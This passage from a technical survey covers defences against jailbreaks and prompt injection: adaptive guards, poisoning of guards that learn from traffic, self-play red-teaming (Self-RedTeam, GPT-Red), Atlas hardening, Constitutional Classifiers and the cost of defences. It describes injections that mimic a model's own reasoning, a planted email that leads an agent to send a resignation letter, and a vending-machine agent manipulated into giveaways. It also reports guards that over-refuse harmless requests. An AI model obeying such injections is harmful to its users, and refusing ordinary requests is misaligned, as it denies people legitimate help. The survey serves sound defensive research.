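A second check can also reveal attacks that the first one missed. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), when the input check allows a prompt but the output check catches the answer, the system saves the prompt as a candidate for its store of known jailbreaks. This process does not record jailbreaks that get past both checks. The operator can also schedule a weekly or monthly search for new jailbreak datasets and research papers.

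Some attacks are much easier to notice. *SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence of the same name against resource exhaustion, in which a prompt makes the model write at enormous length and slows the service for everyone else. The defence does not target jailbreaks, but it shows how learning can work when the system can measure the damage directly.

SHIELD first compares each prompt with a store of known attacks, then searches the prompt for known attack fragments, and finally has a guard model judge it. If an attack gets through, the output's abnormal length triggers an investigation. A program then updates the defence without retraining any model. It tests parts of the prompt on an isolated copy of the target model until it finds the part responsible, and adds that part to the store. If the technique is new, the program also writes a description of it,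 and an optimiser rewrites the guard model's instructions.

As the store grew, the first two checks caught more of the attacks, so fewer prompts needed the slower guard model. But the store has no size limit, and Sivaroopan and colleagues warn that searching it could become slow. They set a cautious similarity threshold so that harmless prompts would pass, and would want human supervision before letting the system loosen it automatically.

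An attacker could also try to exhaust the guard model. Sivaroopan and colleagues limit how much the guard can write and suggest storing any query that reaches the limit for later inspection. An operator worried about jailbreaks could store doubtful prompts in the same way, though someone would have to label them. Jailbreaks have no signal equivalent to reaching the output limit, because a harmful answer can be of normal length.

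### How much harm happens before the fix

The exposure window is the time between the first successful attack and the moment the fix goes live. If attackers obtain r harmful answers per hour and r stays constant, then

Harm before the fix = r × (T_detect + T_label + T_update + T_deploy)

Sangfor's figures give an idea of the middle two terms. Staff spend about 2 hours confirming a threat and preparing the evidence. Writing the examples takes about 5 hours, checking them 3 and training 6, bringing the total to 16. The extra reinforcement-learning stage adds 8 hours. Doing the same work by hand took 40 to 90 hours. None of these figures includes the time before anyone noticed the threat.

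Suppose attackers obtain five harmful answers per hour, the operator needs three days to notice and deployment takes eight hours. All the numbers in this table are assumptions, although the automated labelling and update times match Sangfor's:

| | By hand | Automated | Automated, with earlier detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 72 hours | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Label | 24 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
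| Update | 40 hours | 14 hours | 14 hours |
| Deploy | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Exposure window | 144 hours | 96 hours | 60 hours |
| Harmful answers | 720 | 480 | 300 |

Automation cuts labelling and updating from 64 hours to 16, but it reduces the harm by only a third because the attack still goes undetected for three days. Halving the detection time reduces the harm by almost as much again.

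A constant rate is a poor assumption for a jailbreak that spreads on a forum. If the rate starts at five harmful answers per hour and doubles every day, attackers obtain about 10,900 in 144 hours and 2,600 in 96 hours. Cutting the same 48 hours now prevents about three-quarters of the harmful answers, because the rate is highest in the last days.

The formula counts every harmful answer equally. Peng and colleagues point out that fast updates suit cases where each failure does little damage, or where an attacker needs a long series of answers to achieve anything. If one answer can cause a disaster, a fix the next day is too late. They also hope that well-meaning people will find and report many jailbreaks first, and a bug bounty encourages this. A developer can also look for jailbreaks by attacking its own model before release.

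Even after the fix, a 93.6% reduction on unseen variants would leave about one harmful answer every three hours in this example. An attacker with a search program can also rerun it against the new guard and, judging from the tests of Nasr and colleagues, would often find a working attack well within the 16 hours that an update takes. Learning from observed attacks therefore helps most against the many people who copy a known jailbreak.

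### When attackers supply the training data

A guard that learns from traffic gives attackers some influence over its training. Debar and colleagues warned of a similar problem with intrusion detectors. A false report can teach the guard to block harmless requests or to let harmful ones through.

Huang and colleagues tested both attacks on Rapid Response. With about 1% of the training data tainted, the guard flagged up to 100% of a chosen type of harmless request, or missed up to 96% of harmful requests containing a cue the attacker chose. Generating variants makes the problem worse because it turns each accepted report into several training examples.

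They tried two remedies. A language model that screened reports before use missed about 10% of the tainted ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Replacing the model that writes the variants with MetaSecAlign, which resists prompt injection, worked better. In one test, poisoning had made the guard flag 98% of harmless questions about professional law, and the replacement reduced this to 0%. But the attacks in that test did not adapt to the defence, and MetaSecAlign had already failed against the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues. Huang and colleagues expect adaptive attacks to get past this remedy too.

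Partly for this reason, Sangfor has a person at the start of each round, even though this takes two extra hours. AdaptiveGuard has no human step and trains on whatever its detector flags, so it is probably more exposed. A test before release would catch a guard that had started blocking requests of every kind. Wrongful blocking on a single subject is harder to find, because the test has to include harmless requests on that subject.

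Undoing a bad update can also take more than restoring the previous weights. SESG trains each new guard from the base model, so faults in the last version's weights don't carry over. But it also reuses the examples from every earlier round, so a tainted example would stay in the training data for each new guard until someone found and deleted it.

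## Can a developer find attacks first by attacking its own model?

In proactive self-red-teaming, developers generate attacks on their own model, so they do not have to wait for a real attack to learn from, as a dynamic defence does. If a developer fixes a weakness before release, the exposure window for that attack is zero. The benefit depends on how many of the attacks outsiders will later use can be found by the developer first.

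### A game between attacker and defender

Developers can set up the search as a game in which one player writes attacks and the other tries to withstand them. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, write the objective as

min over π_A of max over π_D of E[ r(x, y) ]

Here π_A is the attacker's policy for choosing a prompt x, and π_D is the defender's policy for choosing a response y. A judging model gives the exchange a score r, which is −1 for an unsafe response and between 0 and 1 for a safe one. The attacker tries to lower the average score and the defender tries to raise it.

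A defender could do well in such a game by refusing every request. Self-RedTeam, the training method in the paper, therefore starts half of its rounds from harmless prompts and lets the attacker gain when the defender refuses one. The defender's reward has two parts. It gains r_harm for a harmless response and loses r_harm for a harmful one. It also gains r_refusal for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses the same amount for doing the opposite. The attacker gets the negative of both parts. With each amount set to 1 for illustration, the main cases are:

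| Prompt | Response | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer without a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The attacker gets a separate reward if its rewritten prompt keeps the original's intent, so that the defender keeps receiving a balanced mix of harmful and harmless requests.

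Liu and colleagues prove that the defender responds safely to every prompt if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. If some prompt got an unsafe response, the attacker could send it every time and bring the average score down to −1. Because a refusal scores at least 0, the defender could then do better by refusing everything, so the game would not be at an equilibrium.

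Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not show that training ever reaches an equilibrium. "Safe" here means safe according to the judging model. The proof also differs from the game they train on. It relies on a defender that refuses everything, but they treat the extra rewards as constraints, one of which forbids refusing harmless requests. The proof would therefore need a different fallback, such as a defender that refuses only harmful prompts.

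During training, the defender can respond to whatever the attacker does. Once the developer releases the model, its weights are fixed and outsiders choose their attacks afterwards. This order would make no difference at an exact equilibrium, but otherwise outsiders have an advantage because they move second.

### Why a frozen opponent soon stops teaching

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from differences between rewards. Leaving aside a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, Liu and colleagues weight each response by

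advantage = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R + ε)

where R is the reward, the mean and standard deviation cover a batch of rounds, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes a response more likely in future.

Suppose a defender trains repeatedly on the same 1,000 attacks. At first it resists 600 of them, so wins and losses get different advantages and the model learns. Once it resists all 1,000, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model stops learning from these attacks, even if it would fail on a new one. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a defender trained on fixed prompts quickly reached near-perfect harmlessness in training, which they attribute to overfitting.

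Freezing the defender causes a similar problem, because the attacker can keep reusing one trick that works. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort attacks into 35 tactics. When the attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic. In self-play, where both sides keep learning, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. The effective number of tactics, which gives less weight to rarely used ones, was 4.6 in self-play and 1.9 against the fixed defender.

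The self-play attacks also differed more in meaning, by 17.8% on a measure of sentence similarity. The original model's perplexity on them was 24.7, compared with 8.6 for attacks from the attacker trained alone, so their wording was more unusual. Unusual wording doesn't necessarily make an attack effective.

### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

Self-RedTeam uses a single set of weights for both players, with instructions that tell the model which role to take. A round with a rewritten prompt goes as follows:

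1. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request from WildJailbreak, a collection of safety training prompts.
2. It reasons in private, then writes a more deceptive version.
3. The defender sees only this version, reasons in private and answers.
4. WildGuard supplies the judgements of harm and refusal that set the rewards.
5. The training program updates the shared weights. It calculates the advantages separately for each role, because the two roles pull the same weights in opposite directions.

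The defender also gets half of the original requests unchanged. Liu and colleagues trained five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which are now dated.

Training with the game alone made the models worse at ordinary chat. Qwen2.5-14B's win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding ordinary questions with answers from the original model raised the win rate to 38.1%, but disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak then succeeded 37.2% of the time, up from 27.2%.

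The paper mainly compares self-play with training a defender against what Liu and colleagues call a static attacker. They report that self-play improved the robustness of Qwen2.5-14B by a further 17.33%, which is a relative change, not a gain in percentage points. Averaging the relative changes in the published scores on 11 safety benchmarks, nine with harmful prompts and two with harmless ones, gives almost the same number. More than half of that average comes from one benchmark, where the attack success rate fell from 0.3% to zero, which counts as a 100% improvement. Without that benchmark, the average is about 9%.

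The same calculation gives very different results for the other models. The table also shows the success rate of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts. Both versions of each model had the extra chat examples.

| Model | Attack success, fixed training prompts | Attack success, self-play | Average relative gain over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5% | 53.9% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 48.9% | 0.6% |
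| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5% | 37.2% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 21.4% | −0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with its safety training removed | 43.2% | 24.0% | 13.8% |

Self-play helped all five models against the disguised prompts, and that consistency is better evidence than the average result. But the "static attacker" was a fixed set of prompts, which appear to have been plainly worded requests. The self-play defender saw disguised prompts in training and had 50% more training examples overall. Some of its advantage may come from simply seeing disguised prompts, rather than from facing an opponent that kept adapting. Comparing it with a defender trained on a large fixed set of disguised prompts would separate these explanations.

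The private reasoning had a mixed effect. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B by self-play without it, only 2.4% of the disguised harmful prompts succeeded, compared with 14.0% when the model could reason. But the version without reasoning had apparently learned to refuse anything suspicious. It answered only 52.8% of harmless prompts that resembled attacks, compared with 85.2% for the version with reasoning. On Qwen2.5-14B, the share of these harmless prompts answered differed by less than one percentage point. Attackers that couldn't reason also produced the least varied attacks of the methods compared.

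### GPT-Red: one attacker against many defenders

OpenAI applied self-play on a much larger scale to build GPT-Red, a separate attacking model used mainly for prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues started it from the weights of GPT-5.5. Their training loop has these steps:

1. The system chooses a task, such as searching the web or editing code, and a defender from a group of models.
2. It chooses where the attack may go, typically the result of one tool call, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender send out a private key.
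3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads what happened and revises it. The system discards these trial runs.
4. The attacker submits a final version. If this breaks the rules of the scenario, its reward is zero.
5. The system inserts a valid attack and lets the defender continue its task from that point.
6. The attacker earns a reward if its goal succeeds. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it can't win simply by stopping work.
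7. The training program updates both models.

The validity checks in step 4 stop the attacker from winning in ways that no real attacker could. For example, someone who controls a web page can change the page's content but not how the browser's search tool works. Programs and language models check that the attack keeps to limits such as format and length. An image used as an attack must still contain the information the user's task requires. For jailbreaks, the system rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation, because the answer would give the user nothing new.

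Attackers also learned to exploit ambiguous rules. In one task, the defender had to avoid Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked it to reply in Chinese. The grader counted any Chinese reply as a violation. Training on that result teaches the defender to satisfy a flawed grader, which helps little against real attackers. Wallace and colleagues describe their checks on attacks as highly effective, but they base this on inspecting examples, not on a measured error rate.

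The group of defenders prevents the attacker from relying on one kind of attack. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. In a later run, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. Many of them failed, so the attacker had apparently learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model.

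Wallace and colleagues compared self-play with frozen attackers in a smaller experiment on instruction-hierarchy tasks. One frozen attacker wrote its attacks without help, another could test its attacks on the defender and revise them, and a third attacker learned through self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and was the most robust on tests it had not trained on. During self-play, the attack success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist a technique, then rose again once the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker were better against nearly every version of the defender, which suggests that the attacker did not forget old techniques.

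GPT-5.6 was trained differently, however. GPT-Red first trained against a range of earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red (2026), the company used it to generate prompt injections for GPT-5.6 only after that training had finished. GPT-5.6 therefore learned from a strong attacker that could no longer learn from its failures. The evidence that a defender learns more from an attacker that is still learning comes from the smaller experiment.

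### Results against people and unfamiliar models

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers by recreating scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025. The target was GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them and the human attackers in 13%.

Some of that lead may come from being able to test attacks on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could query the target, though still worse than GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

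They then took attacks from GPT-Red's training and tried them on versions of GPT that it had not trained against. The attacks still worked, and succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. On ten unfamiliar data-theft tasks against a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones.

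GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation and then sent its attack to the real agent, pretending to be a trusted administrator. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth more than $100 to sell, also for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. This shows that an attack developed in a simulation can work on the real system, but it is a single case, and the simulation closely matched the real agent.

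### How robust is GPT-5.6?

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. Its reported robustness to prompt injection depends heavily on the test:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% succeeded |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9% (GPT-5.1: 5.2%) |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
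| Attacks written by people for the competition | None succeeded, after a person corrected one grading error |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, plus tasks and domains left out of training | Resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |

The perfect score on human attacks is weak evidence of robustness, because people wrote those attacks for earlier models and could not revise them for GPT-5.6. Similarly, GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed template used by Nasr and colleagues but not their search for attacks.

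The last row is more informative. OpenAI measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept one dataset in each domain out of training, along with all agentic coding tasks, in which a model edits files and runs programs. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of such attacks, which shows that the training carried over to new settings, but on the worst of these tests an attack could still succeed almost half the time. A perfect score is impossible because of some grading errors and ambiguous tasks, and OpenAI ran the tests without the additional safeguards that surround the model in its products.

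OpenAI built the attacker, the defender and most of these tests. The result of less than 4% comes from the same attacker that supplied GPT-5.6's training data, so an attacker that uses different methods might succeed more often. OpenAI says in its announcement that the model kept its normal abilities and did not become more resistant by refusing legitimate requests.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also lists jailbreak red-teaming by third parties and a separate test of the model's safeguards by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests, took more than 700,000 GPU hours. This work complements GPT-Red, which had less training on jailbreaks than on prompt injections.

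### Atlas: finding and patching between releases

OpenAI's Atlas browser includes an agent that can read web pages, click and type on the user's behalf. In October 2025, several people outside OpenAI showed prompt injections that worked on it before OpenAI had a fix. Fortune (2025) reported that one used hidden actions in web page buttons to put text on the user's clipboard.

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* described a loop for finding prompt injections internally. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator. The simulator runs the browser agent as if it had encountered the injection and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to improve the injection, and repeats this several times. Outsiders can't see the agent's full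 reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker has more information than they do.

In one example, OpenAI's attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. OpenAI says its attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in external reports.

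OpenAI then trained the agent on attacks that still worked and sent the new version to all Atlas users. It also strengthened the safeguards around the model, since the record of a successful attack can reveal gaps in monitoring or in the model's standing instructions. The account describes this process but gives no attack success rates from before and after the update, so readers can't tell how much it helped. OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Some experts go further and call the risk "a feature not a bug" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

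Such a loop adapts before each release, but the released model stays fixed until the next one. Suppose a developer updates its model every 60 days, and an outsider needs ten days to find an attack that the developer's search missed. If nobody changes anything else, the attack keeps working for the remaining 50 days. A dynamic guard could start blocking it within hours or days of someone noticing it. Outsiders can also spend all 60 days looking for attacks on the same weights, while the developer's attacker is already working on the next version.

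OpenAI combines both approaches. It feeds attacks seen in use back into the Atlas loop, and in the GPT-5.6 system card it promises to continue automated red-teaming after release and to fix jailbreaks that people report. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it repeated its tests for jailbreaks and prompt injection. Calling a defender model "proactive" therefore doesn't fully describe how it adapts. The description should also include how often the developer replaces the model and what can change between replacements.

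### Does self-play cover unknown attacks?

Self-play can find attacks that nobody gave the model. An early version of GPT-Red discovered injections that imitate the target's own reasoning, so the target treats planted instructions as its own conclusions. These attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6. OpenAI had little head start, though, because an outside group independently discovered the same technique at about the same time.

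The limits are easier to see by comparing the attacks that matter with those that training can reach. An operator cares about the worst case over 𝒜, the set of all attacks open to a real attacker. Self-play tries to reduce a narrower worst case:

max S(D, a), taken over all a in 𝒜_T

S(D, a) is again the probability that attack a succeeds, and the smaller set 𝒜_T contains only the attacks that the training rules allow. In GPT-Red's case, the attacker can typically change one tool result or a few unimportant files, but it can't alter privileged files, such as the user's standing instructions to a coding agent. The usual rules would exclude an attack that plants two texts that look harmless separately but mislead the agent together. They would also exclude an attack by someone who already had access to a privileged file.

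Even within those rules, the attacker finds only some of the attacks that would work. Wallace and colleagues note that GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks, and they plan to extend it to all three. The results for agentic coding suggest that resistance can carry over to a domain left out of training, but GPT-Red generated those attacks too, under similar rules.

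Self-RedTeam is a further test because its attacker writes only one message per round. Against PAIR, which also works through a single message, self-play roughly halved the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-14B, from 21.8% to 10.8%. X-Teaming, which works over several turns, still achieved 66% of its harmful goals, down from 76%. With only 50 goals tested, that is a difference of five, which could easily be chance. The smallest Qwen model improved more clearly, but X-Teaming still succeeded on 62% of goals, down from 88%.

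The judge limits coverage too. If it doesn't recognise a kind of harm, attacks that cause that harm earn no reward, so the attacker isn't trained to find them. Liu and colleagues checked whether their results depended on WildGuard by training with Qwen3Guard as the judge instead. The resulting model scored better than the WildGuard-trained one on eight of 11 safety measures, and attacks such as PAIR also had lower success rates when scored by separate judges. The improvement is therefore unlikely to come only from fitting WildGuard's particular judgements. None of these checks would detect a kind of harm that all the judges miss.

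## How much time and computation does a defence use?

Self-play uses most of its computation during training, so the finished model answers as quickly as before. A guard outside the model has to run on every request, so the computation it uses grows with traffic. A single number rarely describes how much time and computation a defence needs, because it can need little in one respect and a lot in another.

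### The kinds of cost

| Cost | What to measure | Who notices it most |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to the first word | Time until text appears on the screen | People in a live conversation |
| Delay to the full answer | Time until the last word arrives | Programs that need the whole answer |
| Extra model calls | Additional runs of any model per request | The operator |
| Tokens | Text that models read and write because of the defence | Operators who rent a model by the token |
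| Memory | Extra peak memory on the graphics processors (GPUs) | Operators who run their own hardware |
| Training computation | Processing before release and at each update | The developer |
| Refused harmless requests | The false positive rate | People with unusual but legitimate questions |
| Lost accuracy | The drop in scores on ordinary tasks | All users |

The computation used to train a guard is spread over all the requests it later handles. It adds little to each request if the guard serves millions of people for months, but more if the operator retrains it every day.

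Wang and colleagues calculate extra delay from two averages:

Extra delay = T(guardrail + model) − T(model)

Here T is the average time from sending a request to receiving the complete response. The measure of extra memory replaces T with peak GPU memory.

Suppose a model shows its first word after 0.5 seconds and takes another 8 seconds to write the rest. The effect of a check depends on when it runs:

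| Set-up | First word | Full answer | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.5 s | 8.5 s | – |
| 0.1 s input check before the model starts | 0.6 s | 8.6 s | 0.1 s |
| 0.1 s input check alongside the model | 0.5 s | 8.5 s | 0 s |
| 0.2 s output check on the finished text | 8.7 s | 8.7 s | 0.2 s |
| Streaming output check, ten tokens at a time | 0.7 s | 8.52 s | 0.02 s |

According to the formula, checking the finished text adds only 0.2 seconds. That is the right figure for a program that needs the whole answer anyway, but a person in a chat window waits 8.7 seconds for any text to appear, instead of half a second.

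Running the input check alongside the model hides the check's delay, because the check finishes before the model produces its first word. It doesn't save any computation, and when the check blocks a prompt, the work the model has already done is wasted. If the check took two seconds and the first word were ready after 0.5 seconds, the system would have to hold back the text for 1.5 seconds or show the user unchecked words.

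### Why streaming checks are affordable

The streaming row assumes that the model writes 400 tokens, one every 0.02 seconds, and that the guard takes 0.02 seconds to check each batch of ten. The tenth token arrives after about 0.68 seconds, and the guard clears the first batch at 0.7. After that, the guard finishes checking each batch before the next one is ready. Bigger batches mean fewer calls to the guard but delay the first word. The operator could instead display each token at once and check it afterwards. The first word would then appear at 0.5 seconds, but the user may see a few harmful words before the answer stops.

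Streaming would take a lot of computation if the guard had to reprocess the answer for every batch. In this example it would process 10 tokens, then 20, then 30 and so on up to 400, for a total of 8,200 tokens. A language model can avoid this by caching its intermediate results for earlier text, so that the guard processes each of the 400 tokens only once.

### Delays measured on guardrails

Wang and colleagues timed guardrails on harmless prompts. The perplexity filter, Llama Guard, SelfDefend and Prompt Guard added almost no delay when they checked prompts, and most of the others added no more than about half a second. GuardReasoner and GradientCuff were much slower. GuardReasoner is slow because it has to write out its reasoning first, one token at a time.

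The same guard was always slower on answers than on prompts. On the speed scale, where 1 is the fastest, Llama Guard's score fell from 1.00 to 0.95 and WildGuard's from 0.88 to 0.74. A guard on answers has to wait for the model to finish and has more text to process. Wang and colleagues point out that a guard on prompts can also save time by stopping the model before it writes anything.

Part of the gap may come from false alarms, because a blocked prompt takes hardly any time. Suppose the 0.1-second input check wrongly blocks 5% of harmless prompts before the model starts. The average response time is then 0.1 + 0.95 × 8.5, or about 8.2 seconds, compared with 8.5 seconds without the check. The false alarms therefore make the extra delay negative. The speed scores come from OR-Bench, on which WildGuard raised many false alarms when it read only prompts.

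The defences rank differently on memory than on speed. GradientCuff is slow but needs almost no extra memory, since it uses the protected model's own gradients. Prompt Guard, a small model, also needs very little. GuardReasoner used the most memory and was also slow.

### Eleven defences and their side effects

SmoothLLM, which runs the model on several altered copies of each prompt, scored 0.82 for speed in these tests, faster than WildGuard on answers. But Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, found it by far the slowest of eleven defences. They tested the defences on six open models, all now dated, and measured tokens, latency, energy, accuracy and refusals. The table shows some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Latency is presumably in seconds, GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and the last column gives full refusals of harmless messages from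 Open Assistant, a collection of real user queries.

| Defence | Tokens read | Tokens written | Latency | Energy (joules) | GSM8K accuracy | Harmless messages refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 504 | 12.5 | 3,005 | 81% | 1.6% |
| Perplexity filter | 77 | 544 | 13.4 | 3,265 | 81% | 42.9% |
| Llama Guard | 789 | 502 | 12.4 | 2,988 | 81% | 2.8% |
| Self-Exam (the model checks its own answer) | 624 | 560 | 14.0 | 3,360 | 81% | 5.1% |
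| Intention Analysis (the model first states the user's aim) | 579 | 634 | 16.4 | 3,868 | 62% | 9.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 404 | 3,016 | 75.2 | 17,883 | 55% | 1.6% |

Zhang and colleagues say SmoothLLM increases latency and energy use by more than 400%, but in their measurements both rose by about 500%, to about six times the baseline. Latency was between 5.8 and 6.1 times the baseline on each of the six models.

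The number of tokens written also rose sixfold, so the copies apparently ran one after another. An operator with spare hardware could run them in parallel, and the user would wait little longer than for a single answer, although the system would still do several times as much work. Parallel running may be why SmoothLLM looked fast to Wang and colleagues.

Llama Guard raised the number of tokens read almost twelvefold with no visible effect on latency. A model can process a prompt's tokens together but has to write its output in sequence, so delay depends mostly on the number of tokens written. An operator who pays per token still pays for the tokens read.

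The accuracy column shows that defences can also reduce accuracy, which latency does not measure. SmoothLLM's random character changes probably damaged some of the numbers in the mathematics problems. PriorityGoal, a long safety prompt that tells the model to put safety before helpfulness, left latency on Llama unchanged but cut its GSM8K accuracy from 81% to 8%. On Mistral, the same prompt lowered accuracy by only 7 percentage points. Llama's large drop may be partly due to answers in a format that the scoring program could not read.

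A defence can also reduce accuracy in only some subjects. Llama Guard did not lower Llama's accuracy on mathematics questions, but lowered it from 53% to 15% on health questions and from 31% to 9% on law questions, possibly because it classifies medical and legal advice as risky. Zhang and colleagues recommend output checks of this kind for consumer applications, where health and law questions are common.

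The study provides much less evidence about protection, because its safety test used plainly worded unsafe questions, not jailbreaks. The test therefore can't show whether SmoothLLM's extra computation helps against the suffix attacks that SmoothLLM was built to stop.

### A cheap default that refuses ordinary messages

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the perplexity filter fully refused between 42.9% and 44.9% of the harmless Open Assistant queries, depending on the model, compared with 1.6% to 2.8% with no defence. They still call rule-based defences such as this filter "often the safest default" for general-purpose assistants that have to be fast. They also name rule-based checks as the most prone to over-refusal, but don't account for this in their recommendation.

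The filter also improved safety only slightly. The share of unsafe questions that Llama answered fell from 7.5% to 7.0%, and the largest improvement on any model was 3.5 percentage points.

The recommendation is based on low latency and unchanged exam scores. Exam questions are a poor test of this filter because they are fairly long and carefully written, so a scoring model gives them low perplexity. Accuracy on GSM8K was the same with and without the filter, which suggests that it blocked few if any problems. Chat messages are often short, and because perplexity is averaged over tokens, one unusual word can push a short message over the threshold.

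Even the latency figure is doubtful. The filter adds no tokens to a prompt, yet the average prompt length rose from 67 to 77 tokens when the filter was used. The average probably covers only the messages the filter let through, and it seems to have blocked mainly short ones.

Of the guardrails Wang and colleagues tested, the perplexity filter, which had a lenient threshold, raised the fewest false alarms. Readers can therefore tell little about a defence's burden on users from its name unless they also know the threshold and the test messages.

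### How a cascade saves computation

A cascade runs a cheap check on all traffic and sends only suspicious cases to a more expensive one. Its average cost per request is

Average cost = c₁ + e · c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the first and second checks and e is the share of traffic that the first check escalates. Suppose the first check costs 1% as much as generating the answer, escalates 5% of traffic, and the second check costs 25%. The average is 1% + 0.05 × 25%, or 2.25%. Running the second check on everything would cost 25%.

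Many false alarms are acceptable at the first check because it sends flagged requests to a second check instead of refusing them. Out of 100,000 harmless requests, it would escalate 5,000. If the second check wrongly blocked 1% of those, 50 requests would be refused, or 0.05% of the total.

Attacks that the first check misses never reach the second. If the first check escalates 90% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. Even a perfect second check couldn't raise that above 90%. An operator can lower the first check's threshold so that it escalates more attacks, but this also raises e and the computational overhead. Someone could also increase the overhead deliberately by sending many suspicious-looking requests. If every request were escalated, this cascade's overhead would be 26%, slightly more than running the second check alone.

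### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

The clearest record of how these costs can fall comes from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained two guards from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The training data came from language models:

1. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each category in the constitution.
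2. Other programs translated and paraphrased these examples or wrapped them in known jailbreak techniques.
3. A model wrote further attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
4. The team fine-tuned one classifier to check the input and another to check the output as it streamed.

The permitted categories are as important as the forbidden ones, because examples about school chemistry and household products train the classifiers not to block a whole subject.

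At each token, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. During training, the estimate at token t was

p = (1 − ω) · pₜ + ω · max(p₁, …, pₜ)

where pₜ is the classifier's direct estimate at that token. The weight ω rose from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. The maximum matches how the system works in use, where a single high score ends the answer. But training on the maximum alone can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then affects the weights. Starting with the direct estimates avoids this.

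Sharma and colleagues reported on two versions, both built on models that are now dated. It is easy to mix up their results:

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model |
| Forbidden subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
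| Extra computation | – | 23.7% |
| Main test | People, for an estimated 3,000 hours or more | Automated jailbreaks, whose success fell from 86% to under 5% |

In the human test, about 183 active participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with a reward of up to $15,000 for a successful jailbreak. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine reports got past six questions at that standard, often by rewording a question until it looked harmless or by producing very long answers that happened to earn points from the automatic grader.

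A system that refuses 44% of ordinary traffic has an advantage in such a test, but nobody could deploy it. The participants did not attack the version that refused few ordinary requests. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against improved classifiers for all four kinds of weapon, and fewer succeeded than against the prototype, but the participants had written those prompts for a different system. These broader classifiers also refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, so the increase of 0.38 percentage points is low partly because that version guarded only one subject. The 0.38 figure is also rough, because it corresponds to about 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations. The increase was larger on chemistry questions.

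One report at first seemed to answer all ten questions, but this was because a software fault kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. A defence that checks text as it streams therefore also depends on how quickly the software stops after a flag.

### Reading the question and the answer together

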